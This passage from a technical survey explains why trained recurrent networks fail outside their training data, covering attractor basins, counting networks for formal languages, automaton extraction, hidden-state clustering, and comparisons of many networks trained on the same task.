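Göring and colleagues trained three types of model, 50 times each, on four trajectories from one basin of the Duffing system. The models were a recurrent network, a reservoir computer (a recurrent network with fixed random weights and a trained readout) and a neural ordinary differential equation, which learns rates of change. They reproduced the training trajectories but failed to generalise to the system's second attractor. The same happened with a system that has two chaotic attractors.

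However much data from one basin the recurrent network was trained on, its errors in the other basin stayed high. With training data from both basins, errors fell quickly as more data was added. All three types of model could learn both attractors, so a lack of capacity does not explain the failure.

In a second experiment, Göring and colleagues took 20 recurrent networks that had learned both basins correctly and continued training each one 20 times on data from only one basin. The error in that basin stayed much the same, but the error in the other rose about 20-fold, so training had erased a correct solution that already fitted the data.

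They traced this to the shape of the training loss around the correct solution. In five of the networks, they counted the directions in weight space along which the loss curved upwards. This curvature tends to hold the weights in place. On average, about 172 of the 504 directions curved upwards with data from both basins, and about 103 with data from only one. The number of flat directions rose from about 182 to 311. Weights can move along a flat direction without noticeably worsening the fit to the observed basin, even if this destroys the other attractor.

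The theorem does not determine which of the many possible solutions training will find, but these experiments suggest that training tends to find solutions with a single attractor. The starting weights contribute to this. With the small weights that researchers normally use, every untrained network in one sample had a single stable fixed point. Larger starting weights gave more attractors but made the networks almost impossible to train.

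Göring and colleagues note that a trained network often sends every state in the missed basin to an attractor it has learned. Because the trajectory then ends among familiar states, a monitor that flags unfamiliar states can miss the failure, as happened with the world model of Seo and colleagues.

### Probing a basin that training never visited

The two results are compatible because they start from different information. Ságodi and colleagues measure the flow of the trained network, whereas the theorem of Göring and colleagues concerns what can be inferred from training data. Anyone with the weights can start the network in a basin that training never visited and see what it does.

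For the Duffing system, Göring and colleagues ran their models from a grid of 100 starting states that covered both basins. This kind of test can show whether the network has a second attractor, where it is and which starting states lead to it. If the network has a slow manifold there, researchers can measure the drift along it and apply the same bound. But a grid is practical only in a few dimensions. In a large network, researchers have to start from states that plausible unfamiliar inputs produce, and they may miss other attractors.

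To judge whether a network is wrong, a researcher needs to know where its state should go as well as where it does go. In a memory task, the stored value should stay the same, so any drift is an error. A reconstructed system should move, so the researcher has to check whether it moves in the right way. Suppose one network has attractors at 3.16 and −3.16, while another sends every state to 3.16. Probing distinguishes the two, but data from the right-hand hollow fit both. Choosing between them takes further information, such as knowing that the landscape is symmetrical or releasing the real mass on the left and seeing where it stops. Agreement between several trained networks would be weak evidence, since networks with the same bias towards a single attractor can all be wrong. Göring and colleagues recommend testing a model's new predictions by experiment.

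When a task has an explicit rule, such as counting symbols or remembering an angle, the researcher knows the right answer for every input. Comparing that answer with a probe's result can reveal a failure before such an input comes up in use.

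## Single networks taken apart: counting and formal languages

A formal language is a set of strings that obey an exact rule, such as having an odd number of ones, so researchers know the right answer for strings of any length. The rule also determines which histories a correct network must distinguish. Two histories can share a state only if every continuation has the same right answer after both. Two states are enough to track whether the number of ones is odd. The language aⁿbⁿ, whose strings are some number of "a"s followed by the same number of "b"s, needs a separate state for each count of "a"s, because each count requires a different number of "b"s to follow. Researchers can therefore check whether a network's hidden states make the necessary distinctions, which is rarely possible for ordinary text.

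### Counting up near one point and down near another

The one-unit counter in the first section had hand-picked weights, but trained networks can count in a similar way. *Representation Beyond Finite States*, by Wiles, Blair and Bodén, shows this for networks with two hidden units, a design that Wiles and Elman first trained on aⁿbⁿ strings in 1995. Such a network reads one string after another and predicts the next symbol at each step. It cannot predict when the "a"s will stop, but once the first "b" arrives, it should predict the remaining "b"s and then the "a" that starts the next string.

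Each letter updates the hidden state differently, and each update has its own fixed point. In the network that Wiles and colleagues analyse, the fixed point for "a" is an attractor at (0.44, 0.03). As the network reads "a"s, the state approaches this point, landing on alternate sides of it. The first "b" moves the state close to the fixed point for "b", a saddle point at (0.05, 0.41). Further "b"s push the state away from this point, again on alternate sides, until the last "b" moves the state across the readout's boundary and the network predicts an "a".

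The alternation comes from negative eigenvalues. The largest in magnitude is −0.775 for "a" and −1.36 for "b", so each "a" shrinks the displacement that stores the count and each "b" enlarges it. After n of each, its size is approximately

c (0.775 × 1.36)ⁿ,

where c is a constant. If the product of the two magnitudes were exactly 1, the final displacement would be the same for every n, and a single boundary would work at all lengths. Here it is 1.054, so the final displacement grows by about 5 per cent with each additional pair of letters.

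This matching is one of two conditions that Rodriguez, Wiles and Elman identified in 1999. The other is that the fixed point for "a" lies on the line along which the saddle point for "b" attracts. The first "b" then pulls the state along that line to the saddle point, leaving only the displacement that stores the count. Bodén and Blair (2003), in *Learning the Dynamics of Embedded Clauses*, checked both conditions on 60 networks of a different design. The product averaged 0.96 (standard deviation 0.07), and the distance of the fixed point from the line averaged 0.00.

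Many of the networks trained on counts from 1 to 11 also handled 12 and 13, and one reached 18. Another training method tries new weights and keeps them only if they improve the predictions. Wiles and colleagues report that a network trained this way sometimes gained several counts at once, in one case going from 42 to 49.

Precision limits how high the network can count. At an eigenvalue of −0.775, only about 1 per cent of the initial displacement remains after 18 "a"s, so a little noise can change the count. An eigenvalue closer to −1 preserves more of the displacement, but at −1 the fixed point stops attracting. The best weights are therefore close to a point where the dynamics change abruptly. Ordinary gradient training repeatedly found the solution and then lost it.

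The same mechanism extends to aⁿbⁿcⁿ. While the network reads "b"s, it counts down along one direction to predict the first "c" and counts up along another to track how many "c"s should follow. In one network, the matching pairs of eigenvalues were −0.725 and −1.42 (product 1.03) and −0.762 and −1.34 (product 1.02). Rodríguez (2001), in *Simple Recurrent Networks Learn Context-Free and Context-Sensitive Languages by Counting*, found networks that also copy and store counts, with some counts stored in slight displacements of the trajectory. A distance measure could easily miss such displacements.

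### Why some ways of counting reach further

Bodén and Blair trained 1,200 networks on counts from 1 to 10. In their design, the input multiplies the state, so each letter has its own recurrent weights. About 150 learned the task, in three different ways.

| Movement around the fixed points | Eigenvalues | Share of solutions | Average count reached | Highest count reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillating | negative | about 80% | 18.9 | 29 |
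| Spiralling | complex | about 15% | 12.6 | 19 |
| Monotonic (always on the same side) | positive | about 5% | generalised poorly | not reported |

These are each network's best results at any point during a further round of training, so a single test at the end would probably have given lower figures.

A rough calculation suggests why oscillation helps. In a monotonic network, the last "b" has to cross the boundary and the one before it must not. The final displacement can therefore vary by a factor of at most 1.36, if each "b" enlarges it by that much. In an oscillating network, the second-to-last "b" leaves the state on the other side of the fixed point, away from the boundary. Only the "b" before that could cross too early, so the final displacement can vary by a factor of 1.36², or 1.85. With a product of 1.054, the final displacement stays within a factor of 1.36 for about six successive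 counts and within 1.85 for about twelve. The same mismatch should therefore cause a monotonic network to fail after about half as many counts. (This is only approximate, because short strings leave the state too far from the fixed points for the linear approximation to be accurate.)

In the spiralling networks, the average magnitudes of 0.97 and 1.27 do not match. Bodén and Blair explain that the outward spiral eventually merges with a closed loop around the fixed point, which limits how far the network can count down.

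The eigenvalues distinguished these networks even though all of them were perfect on the training lengths. Wiles and colleagues report the same weakness in monotonic simple recurrent networks, so that result holds in more than one design. But Bodén and Blair compare types of solution rather than individual networks, and they do not report whether the oscillating networks with a product closer to 1 reached higher counts. That would be a stronger test of the eigenvalue account.

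Bodén and Blair's next experiment shows that a plausible reading of the geometry can mislead. They continued training the networks on balanced parentheses, where "a" opens a bracket, "b" closes one, and the two can alternate. On 100 new strings, ten oscillating networks averaged 78 correct and ten spiralling ones averaged 52. They acknowledge that this conflicts with what the geometry suggests. A spiralling network seems better suited to the task because its state is nearly the same after "aaaabb" as after "aa", and both strings leave two brackets open, whereas an oscillating network keeps these states in different places.

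### A tree of histories that collapses

Counting without limit requires unlimited precision, but checking whether the number of ones in a binary sequence is odd requires only two states. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) studied how a network finds such a solution. They trained a network of 100 ReLU units on all binary sequences of up to 10 symbols. After training, it was accurate on sequences of up to 10,000 symbols, the longest they tested.

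At each stage of training, the researchers treated the hidden state after each sequence as a state of an automaton, and counted two hidden states as the same if they were within a small distance of each other. The untrained network had few distinct states, because its small weights kept the hidden states close together. The states then spread out into a tree, with a separate branch for every input history. A complete tree for sequences of up to 10 binary symbols has 2,047 nodes, including the start. At this stage the network fitted its training data by memorising these histories, and it did not generalise to longer ones.

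Once the training error had reached about zero, branches began to merge. Eventually every transition led to an existing state, and the error on long sequences dropped at all lengths at once. This happened because longer inputs could no longer take the network to a new state. If each state contains only histories with an even number of ones or only histories with an odd number, and its output is correct, the network also answers correctly on every longer sequence.

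Van Rossem and Saxe use the continuity of the functions that the network computes to explain why hidden states merge, even though the training objective doesn't directly reward merging. Suppose two histories should give the same outputs, and the network gives the right outputs for one of them. Moving the other's hidden state closer to the first one's also moves its output closer to the right answer, so gradient descent can reduce the error by bringing the two states together.

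To make this precise, they model two nearby hidden states that training can move freely, together with the outputs that follow from them. Let d² be the initial squared distance between the states, N the number of continuations in the training data, and y² the average squared difference between the outputs that the untrained network gives after the same continuation. Let s be the speed at which training changes the hidden states relative to the outputs. The final squared distance is then

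A/2 + √(A²/4 + B²), with A = d² − N s y²/d².

B² is N s times the average squared difference between the correct outputs. If these outputs ever differ, B is positive and the states stay apart. If they always agree, B is zero and the states merge when A is negative. For example, suppose the outputs agree, d² = 1, y² = 0.1 and s = 1. With 5 continuations, A is 0.5, so the states end closer together but remain separate. With 20, A is −1 and they merge.

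The size of the initial weights matters because it determines how close together the states start. If each step of the untrained network multiplies distances by some G below 1, long histories start much closer together than short ones. van Rossem and Saxe arrive at the approximate condition

C < N Gⁿ⁻ᵐ,

where m is the length of the shorter history, n the length of the shortest continuation and C an unknown constant that depends on the network. If n = 0 and C/N = 100, for example, a G of 0.5 allows histories to merge from a length of 7. A G of 0.8 would require a length of 21, which a training set of 10-symbol sequences does not contain.

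The experiments support several predictions of this account. All 103,460 pairs of states that merged had identical future outputs. States merged only above a certain history length, so the final automaton still contained many redundant states, but a standard algorithm reduced it to the correct two states. Networks trained on randomly generated automata and networks with tanh units gave similar results. However, the theory covers only pairs of nearby states, and some pairs that should have merged never did, possibly because they were never close enough during training.

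van Rossem and Saxe also varied the amount of training data and the initial weights. Every network fitted its training set, but accuracy on sequences of length 100 jumped from guessing to perfect when there was enough data and the weights were small enough. The number of states dropped sharply at the same boundary. An automaton extracted from short sequences could therefore serve as a forecast that training accuracy cannot provide, although they did not set up the comparison as a forecast for new networks.

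### Reading an automaton from hidden states

Researchers were extracting automata from recurrent networks long before this work. The methods vary, but they usually follow the same steps:

1. Run the network on a sample of strings and divide its hidden states into groups, with a grid like DeepStellar's or a clustering algorithm.
2. For each group and each input symbol, record which group the next state belongs to.
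3. Give each group the output that the network produces there.
4. Merge any groups that no continuation can distinguish.

If each symbol leads from each group to exactly one group, the result is a **deterministic finite automaton**. It accepts or rejects strings of any length, so a researcher can compare it with the correct automaton to look for strings on which the network may fail.

Kolen argued in *Fool's Gold* (1993) that this procedure can produce automata that do not describe the network. One reason is sensitivity to initial conditions, which means that tiny differences between states grow until they affect the output. Kolen's example is a network with three tanh units that outputs A or B depending on the sign of the first unit. He started it from 1,000 points within a ball of radius 0.01. After 17 steps some points gave A and others B, and after 50 they had spread across the whole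 region that the network visits. If an extraction method treats the ball as one state, that state will lead to different outputs for no apparent reason.

Smaller groups only postpone the problem. If each step doubles the distance between two states, making the groups ten times smaller delays the split by three or four steps. Kolen argues that two states count as the same state of an automaton only if they give the same outputs for all future inputs, and being close together does not guarantee this. The same issue affects the automata of van Rossem and Saxe, who treat nearby vectors as identical. In their case, the accuracy on sequences of 10,000 symbols is good evidence that the remaining differences do not grow.

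Kolen's other objection concerns how the researcher divides the space. For example, an observer might record at regular intervals whether a dot on a spinning wheel is on the left or the right. At any one speed, the runs of "left" and "right" differ in length by at most one. Over many speeds, the records form a language that no finite automaton can recognise, similar to aⁿbⁿ. Dividing the wheel into three regions instead produces a language of the more complex aⁿbⁿcⁿ kind. The dot moves the same way in both cases, so the difference in complexity comes from the method of recording.

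Counting networks are a practical example of the first objection, because states for high counts lie close together but lead to different later behaviour. An automaton extracted from such a network can also predict failures that do not happen. Wiles and colleagues note that an automaton with 22 states can accept exactly the strings aⁿbⁿ with n from 0 to 10. It would reject every longer string, whereas a trained network often handles several longer ones.

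The opposite error is for the extracted rules to be more accurate than the network they came from. Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023), in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*, cite earlier work in which this happened on long strings. This is a good result for someone who wants the rules, but an automaton that classifies a string correctly where the network fails cannot be used to predict that failure.

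### Testing whether hidden states cluster by meaning

Muškardin and colleagues tested the assumption behind these methods, that hidden states with the same meaning form clusters. They used 59 regular languages (those a finite automaton can recognise), so they knew the correct automaton for each. Of 1,416 networks trained on strings of up to 15 symbols, they kept the 1,350 that were at least 80 per cent accurate. They then ran each network and the correct automaton on the same 2,000 strings and labelled about 10,000 hidden states per network with the automaton's state at the same point in the string.

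For a cluster k, they define the ambiguity as

−Σ p(q) log p(q),

where p(q) is the share of the cluster's hidden states that belong to automaton state q. The base of the logarithm is the number of automaton states, so ambiguity ranges from 0, when all the hidden states in the cluster have the same label, to 1, when they are spread evenly over all labels. In an automaton with four states, a cluster with 90 per cent of one label and 10 per cent of another has an ambiguity of 0.23.

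A logistic regression given the labels perfectly separated all the automaton states in 91 per cent of the networks. A researcher who does not know the correct automaton has no labels, so the clustering results are more relevant in practice. The k-means algorithm, which assigns each hidden state to the nearest of k centres, produced perfect clusters in 58 per cent of the networks when k was eight times the number of automaton states. The average ambiguity was 0.018, but the worst was 0.67.

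The choice of clustering algorithm strongly affected the results. One setting of mean shift was perfect in 1,331 of the 1,350 networks, but it sometimes divided about 2,500 hidden states into as many as 1,500 clusters. Low ambiguity means little when clusters contain so few hidden states. GRUs generally gave the clearest clusters, and simple networks with ReLU units gave the least clear.

Ambiguity fell as accuracy rose during training, with rank correlations between −0.87 and −0.96 in the three examples Muškardin and colleagues show. When a network remained accurate on strings of 100 to 200 symbols, its ambiguity stayed constant on those strings. This suggests that rising ambiguity could accompany failure on long strings. But calculating ambiguity requires the correct automaton, and anyone who has the automaton can check the network's answers directly. They did not test whether ambiguity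 on short strings predicts errors on longer ones.

In *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden-State Vectors and Semantic Structures*, a later version of the study, Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2024) added context-free languages, the class that includes aⁿbⁿ and balanced parentheses. Clustering became substantially less accurate. They conclude that clustering works for regular languages, especially in well-trained networks, but is not a reliable way to simplify networks that process natural language. Kolen's warning therefore applies mainly where the task needs more than a finite set of states.

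### Two failures at about five times the training length

*RNN Generalization to Omega-Regular Languages* provides a test of whether the number of states in the correct automaton predicts which networks will fail. The automata for its 27 tasks had between 3 and 105 states. Each input represents an infinite string in finite form, as an opening part, a separator and a block that repeats forever. The researchers trained a network with 256 hidden units on each task, using inputs of length 2 to 64, and tested it on lengths up to 512.

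Of the 27 networks, 25 (92.6 per cent) generalised perfectly or nearly perfectly. The number of automaton states did not correlate significantly with accuracy beyond the training lengths (r = 0.115, p = 0.567). This is only weak evidence that complexity is irrelevant, because 23 of the networks scored above 99.9 per cent, which left little variation to explain. Each result also comes from a single training run.

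Both networks that failed were perfect on strings somewhat longer than those in training. The accuracy of one began to fall at a length of about 300 and that of the other at about 345, and both fell to 50 per cent, which is no better than guessing. During training, their accuracy on strings of length 512 had been unstable. One network rose to 100 per cent and then dropped to 50, while the other alternated between those values. The researchers say this instability predicted the failures, but it is itself a measurement of performance on long strings.

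They did not test any method of reading the hidden states, and they leave automaton extraction to future work. Besides accuracy, they measured only the overall size of the trained weights, which correlated strongly with the number of automaton states (r = 0.880). They suggest a possible cause, which is that in both tasks the correct automaton has an accepting state it can never leave, so the network has to remember for the rest of the string that it has reached this state.

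A fixed-point analysis could test this explanation. If the memory fades as in the earlier example, where the readout needs a tenth of the original signal, a network that fails after 300 steps would have an eigenvalue of about 0.992. It would retain 61 per cent of the memory after 64 steps, the longest training length, so training would give little sign of the problem. If the memory is instead a stable fixed point with its own basin, fading cannot be the cause.

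### Small networks that resist explanation

ARC published AlgZoo in January 2026 to make concrete the question of how completely anyone can understand a trained recurrent network from its weights. ARC's researchers count a network as explained when they can estimate its accuracy by reasoning from the weights at least as efficiently as by running it on random examples. For a full understanding, they also require that the explanation leave little about the network's performance to coincidence.

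They succeeded with the ten-weight network, which reads two numbers and picks the smaller. They worked out from its weights where its decision boundary departs from the correct one, and calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, close to the measured rate. They believe they more or less understand a 32-weight network that finds the second-largest of three numbers with 98.5 per cent accuracy, though they had to use approximate symmetries in its weights to keep the number of cases manageable.

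The 432-weight network does the same task for ten numbers, using 16 hidden units, and ARC has not been able to explain it fully. The researchers identified what five of the units do. One stores approximately the largest number before the latest one, or zero if none of those earlier numbers is positive. Others compare the latest number with the largest so far, or with the largest when one recent number is left out. The researchers extended this idea to build a network by hand, which has 22 hidden units and is 99 per cent accurate. But most of the other 11 units in the trained network have dense connections that do not fit the pattern, and small errors in the approximations matter more as the analysis covers more units.

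Readers have since taken the analysis further. A comment titled *Okay, you successfully nerd-sniped me into interpreting the model :)* gives a formula for the recurrent input to some of the units:

a(δ) M + b(δ) max(S, 0).

M is the largest number so far, S the second largest, and δ the number of steps since the largest appeared. The coefficients a and b differ from unit to unit. The formula accounts for 99.2 per cent of the variance in these units. The commenter had not examined the other ten units and did not know how the network tracks the position of the second-largest number.

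Martin Keane sorted the units into groups, including some that compare numbers, by their behaviour and recurrent weights. He also recorded which ReLU units are active at each step. Once that pattern is fixed, every update is linear, so the updates combine into a single linear operation. Keane reported that he was getting close to an explanation but did not understand everything about the network.

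ARC wants to explain accuracy on ordinary random numbers, so this work does not test out-of-distribution behaviour, but even the partial formula suggests a test. When fewer than two of the numbers are positive, the term max(S, 0) is zero, and the units it describes carry no information about the size of the second-largest number. This happens in about 1 per cent of ordinary sequences of ten. Subtracting 1 from every number would leave the right answers unchanged but raise that share to about 51 per cent. The network should then make many more errors, unless the units not yet explained carry the missing information.

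## Comparing many networks trained on the same task

Studying a single network in detail may show why it fails, but not whether other networks fail for the same reason. Researchers can instead train hundreds of networks on the same task, with the same settings but different random starting weights. These networks do equally well on training inputs but often behave differently on unfamiliar ones. Training performance cannot explain those differences, so researchers can check whether the networks' hidden states on training inputs predict them. For the prediction test described in the first section, they can choose a measure of the hidden states using some of the networks and try it on the rest.

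### Three networks that agree until the task ends

Two units are enough to show how equally good networks can part ways. Suppose the update is h(t+1) = W h(t), the network starts at (1, 0), and the task is to reach (0, 1) after two steps. These three matrices all do so exactly:

| Rows of W | State after 1 step | After 2 steps | After 4 steps | After 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.71, −0.71), (0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, 0.71) | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) |
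| (1/6, −1/48), (4/3, 7/12) | (0.17, 1.33) | (0, 1) | (−0.02, 0.31) | (−0.005, 0.08) |
| (2/3, −4/3), (1/3, 7/3) | (0.67, 0.33) | (0, 1) | (−4, 5) | (−20, 21) |

The first network moves around a circle forever, the second decays to zero and the third grows without limit. Their outputs at step 2 are identical, but their hidden states at step 1 differ. Because the update is linear, the first two steps determine W and therefore all later steps. This is not guaranteed in larger nonlinear networks.

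Turner and colleagues trained 10,000 networks with two tanh units on a continuous-time version of this task, in which the state had to reach the target at time 10. Some networks had a stable fixed point near the target, some had a limit cycle that passed close to it, and some passed through the target and then decayed to zero. The starting weights largely determined which kind of solution a network learned. None of the networks with ReLU units had a limit cycle, but some diverged.

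### Timing and comparison tasks

For their main experiments, the researchers trained 400 simple recurrent networks, with 20 to 50 units each, on each of three tasks. The first, delayed discrimination, is the comparison of two pulses described in the first section. In interval discrimination, one pulse arrives after 10 to 30 steps and another 10 to 30 steps later, and the network has to signal which interval was longer. In interval reproduction, a "Ready" pulse and a "Set" pulse arrive 20 to 50 steps apart, and the network has to produce a "Go" pulse after the same interval. Training stopped once the mean squared error fell to 0.0001, so the networks' outputs on training inputs were almost identical. The researchers then raised the pulse sizes, delays and intervals beyond their trained ranges.

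Two of the networks for interval reproduction show how a plot of training states can hint at a later failure. One used the same path through state space to time both intervals. The Ready pulse put the state at the start of this path, which ended in a Go pulse, and the Set pulse moved it back to an earlier point. If Set came too late, the state reached the end of the path first, and the network produced its Go pulse before receiving Set. The other network kept the two intervals in separate regions, and its path from Ready to Set was almost circular. On longer intervals this path turned out to be a limit cycle, so two intervals that differ by a full turn would leave the network in the same state.

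Other failures were not visible in the plots. In some cases, a Set pulse that arrived after the Go pulse produced a second output. Turner and colleagues note that nobody could have deduced this from a PCA of activity on training inputs.

The networks for delayed discrimination also differed in how they stored the first pulse. Some held its size at a slow point, while others followed a limit cycle that varied with the size. Both kinds gave correct outputs in training, even though the delay varied and the second pulse could arrive at any point in the cycle. With larger pulses and longer delays, the output of a network with limit cycles began to oscillate. For interval discrimination, the link between trajectories on training inputs and behaviour outside the trained range was less clear.

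### Reducing a network to a small graph

To sort 1,200 networks by mechanism, the researchers wrote an algorithm that turns each one into a graph, which they call its **reduced dynamics**:

1. Run the network without input from a chosen starting state and record its trajectory.
2. At suitable points on the trajectory, give the network a pulse that the task allows. In interval reproduction, for example, each trial has only one Ready pulse and one Set pulse.
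3. Follow each new trajectory until it repeats itself or almost stops, which can take much longer than the task requires.
4. Join two trajectories where they converge. The criterion is the distance between a state on one and a state on the other, divided by the average distance that these states move in one step.
5. Merge neighbouring nodes according to a list of rules, until little remains except the outputs and the transitions between them.

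A limit cycle appears in the finished graph as a node with an arrow back to itself. The graph leaves out how long anything takes, so two networks can have the same graph and still mistime their Go pulses by different amounts.

A few graphs covered most of the networks for each task. Four graphs covered 93 per cent of the networks for interval reproduction, and another four covered 88 per cent of those for interval discrimination. The networks for delayed discrimination varied more, and their eight most common graphs covered 69 per cent.

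### How much the training states reveal

Finding a network's graph requires long runs outside the training conditions, so Turner and colleagues tested whether a classifier could predict it from hidden states on training inputs alone. They measured the trajectories during the parts of a trial with no input. Some measurements described a single trajectory, such as its greatest and least curvature, its final speed and the ratio of its initial to its final speed. Others compared two parts of the trial, for example by the angle between their trajectories or how widely a flat boundary could separate them. The researchers trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to predict the graph from these measurements on 90 per cent of the networks. They tested it on the remaining 10 per cent and averaged the results over 50 random splits.

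They report Cohen's kappa instead of plain accuracy. If p is the share of correct predictions and c the share expected by chance, given how common each class is and how often the classifier chooses it, then

κ = (p − c)/(1 − c).

Chance gives 0 and perfect prediction gives 1.

| Task | Type of network | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed discrimination | simple | 0.46 |
| Interval discrimination | simple | 0.45 |
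| Interval reproduction | simple | 0.37 |
| Interval reproduction | GRU | 0.61 |
| Interval reproduction | LSTM | 0.52 |

The percentage correct for a given kappa depends on the chance accuracy, c. If c were 30 per cent, a kappa of 0.37 would correspond to 56 per cent correct, 0.46 to 62 per cent and 0.61 to 73 per cent. The states on training inputs therefore contain information about how a network will behave on other inputs, but a classifier that uses them still puts many networks in the wrong class.

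Some of the errors have an obvious cause. For interval reproduction, the classifier confused two classes whose activity is similar during the trained intervals and differs only after the Go pulse, so no measurement of those intervals is likely to separate them. But for interval discrimination, the classifier could tell networks with limit cycles from networks without them.

The researchers tested the classifier on held-out networks, which is a strength of the study. Its weaknesses are that they included curvature as a feature because they had seen networks with circular paths, and that they compared the classifier only with chance. They admit that their choice of features was somewhat arbitrary and relied on cross-validation to guard against overfitting, but cross-validation does not correct for choosing features after looking at the same networks.

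The classifier also predicts only a network's mechanism, not whether the network will fail. The network that produces Go too early and the one that goes round in circles both fail on long intervals. Classifying them correctly lets a researcher anticipate the kind of mistake each will make, but it helps in choosing a reliable network only if some classes generalise and others do not.

### What stays the same across architectures

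Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues had reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019). They trained thousands of networks on a few standard tasks, including the three-bit memory task that Sussillo and Barak had studied, and systematically varied the architecture and other settings. The shapes of the trajectories differed between architectures, but the arrangement of the fixed points was often the same.

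A change of coordinates shows how this is possible. Take any network with update F, choose an invertible matrix M and define new states g = Mh. A network with the update

g(t+1) = M F(M⁻¹g(t), x(t))

and a readout that first multiplies g by M⁻¹ gives the same output as the original on every input, familiar or not. Its trajectories can look quite different. If M multiplies one unit by 10, for instance, a circle becomes a long ellipse. Yet each fixed point of one network corresponds to a fixed point of the other, and the Jacobian there, MJM⁻¹, has the same eigenvalues as J.

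Differences in shape can therefore be harmless, whereas a difference in the number or stability of the fixed points means that the dynamics really differ. Someone who wants to carry a reading over from one architecture to another should put more trust in fixed points and eigenvalues than in the look of a PCA plot or in Euclidean distances between states. (Mahalanobis distance also survives the change of coordinates, because the covariance matrix changes along with the states.)

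Turner and colleagues call the contradiction between the two studies superficial and attribute it partly to their use of unexpected inputs and partly to the choice of tasks. They conjecture that the tasks in the universality study require an informative output at every moment, while their own require one only at the end of a trial. A network that has to report three stored bits continuously has less freedom during a trial than one that only has to answer at the end.

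A shared arrangement of fixed points does not show which networks will do badly. Turner and colleagues also trained networks on context-dependent integration, in which a network receives two streams of numbers and a cue determines which one it has to add up. All the networks formed an approximate line attractor. The researchers then gave them five input patterns, each designed to sum to zero, so that any remaining output was an error. The size of the error varied considerably, even among networks with very low training error.

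They compared these errors with five properties of the linearised dynamics around the line attractor, including the effective dimension of the response to random input, the second-largest eigenvalue, and how well a linear decoder could recover an input from three steps earlier. None of the five correlated more than weakly with the errors. The five did not include the largest eigenvalue, an obvious candidate on which the memory forecasts of the earlier sections depend. The result therefore counts against several plausible readings but does not test those forecasts.

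### Training networks away from the usual solution

If hundreds of networks share an arrangement of fixed points, the task may require it, or ordinary training may simply favour it. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, tried to separate these possibilities by penalising new networks for resembling earlier ones. They first train a reference network in the usual way. They then train a second network on the same task with an additional penalty proportional to

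r²(X, Y) = 1 − min_B ||XB − Y||² / ||Y||²,

where the rows of X are the new network's hidden states, the rows of Y are the reference network's states on the same inputs, and B is the best matrix for predicting one from the other. The penalty is largest when a linear regression can reconstruct the reference states perfectly. A third network gets a penalty for resembling either of the first two.

Before computing the penalty, they remove the part of each state that the readout uses. Two networks that both give the right answers must have similar values in that part, so penalising similarity there would interfere with learning the task.

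The direction of the regression also matters. Suppose the new network copied the reference states and added irrelevant activity with 99 times as much variance. Predicting the new states from the reference states would then explain only about 1 per cent of the variance, so the two networks would look unrelated. Predicting the reference states from the new ones would explain all of the variance, revealing the copy.

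Qian and Pehlevan used networks of 128 units and three tasks: context-dependent integration, the three-bit memory, and MemoryPro, in which the network must store an angle and output it after a delay. For comparison, they trained 40 ordinary networks per task, with ten random seeds for each of four scales of starting weights. These networks learned the familiar solutions: two line attractors for the integration task, a cube of stable fixed points for the three-bit memory, and a ring for MemoryPro.

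The penalised networks stored the same information in moving states. For the three bits, the second network had no fixed point that stabilised any of the eight memories. The third had a fixed point at each corner of the cube, but none was stable. For the angle, the second network's states rotated around a line of unstable fixed points, and the direction that encoded the angle rotated with the states.

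A network can hold a memory even if its hidden state never settles. Qian and Pehlevan compare their networks to a theory in which the phase difference between two oscillations carries the memory. If both oscillations advance by 30 degrees per step, a difference of 90 degrees stays at 90 degrees. If their speeds differ by 0.1 degrees per step, the stored value is wrong by 10 degrees after 100 steps. To forecast such a network's behaviour, a researcher needs to know how fast the phase difference drifts. A search for fixed points would find only the unstable points in the middle of the oscillations, which might lead the researcher to conclude wrongly that the network cannot hold a memory for long.

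To see whether the new solutions also behaved differently, the researchers changed the noise in all three tasks. They also lengthened the trials in the first two, and in MemoryPro they changed the share of the time during which the network had to remember the angle without seeing it. The ordinary networks usually did better under the conditions they had trained on. Outside them, the results were mixed:

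- **Context-dependent integration:** the third network did moderately better than the ordinary ones when the input was very noisy, and it remained robust on longer trials.
- **Three-bit memory:** most networks performed almost identically, but the third had a moderate advantage at high noise.
- **MemoryPro:** the second network did much better than the ordinary ones when both the noise and the memory load were high, and much worse when the load was low. The third never did better than the ordinary ones.

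The absence of stable fixed points is therefore not a reliable warning of failure, even in a memory task. The evidence that these solutions generalise better is weaker. Each task has only one second network and one third network, so even though each was tested under many conditions, some of the better results could come from the particular network rather than its type of solution. Training a population of penalised networks would show how much of the advantage comes from the oscillating mechanism.

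The experiment also limits what one can conclude from universality. The shared fixed points are what ordinary training tends to produce on these tasks, so it is reasonable to expect them in another network trained the same way, but a network trained with a different objective needs its own analysis.

### Measuring how similar two networks' dynamics are

Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, asked what makes independently trained networks more or less alike. They trained 3,400 networks in 68 groups of 50, and the networks within each group differed only in their random starting weights. The tasks were remembering several bits, delayed discrimination, generating sine waves, and path integration, in which the network tracks its position from its speed and direction. They trained each network until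 it reached a fixed error threshold for its task, so the networks in a group had similar training performance.

They compared the networks with **dynamical similarity analysis**, a method by Ostrow and colleagues that Qian and Pehlevan used as well. It works as follows:

1. Record each network's hidden states on the training trials and keep the principal components that explain 99 per cent of the variance.
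2. Join each state to earlier states from the same trajectory to form a longer vector. This gives a linear model a better chance of describing nonlinear motion.
3. Fit a matrix A that predicts the next long vector from the present one.
4. For two networks with matrices A₁ and A₂, find the rotation or reflection C that brings the matrices closest together. The distance between the networks is

d = min_C ||A₁ − C A₂ C⁻¹||,

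where the double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

The average of d over all 1,225 pairs in a group of 50 measures how much the networks' dynamics differ.

The states of two networks might go round the same circle, one by 10 degrees per step and the other by 20. Comparing the shapes would show no difference. Without the joining in step 2, A₁ and A₂ are rotations by 10 and 20 degrees, and d is 0.25. If the second network's states also turned by 10 degrees per step, d would be 0, even if their circle were larger or lay in a different plane.

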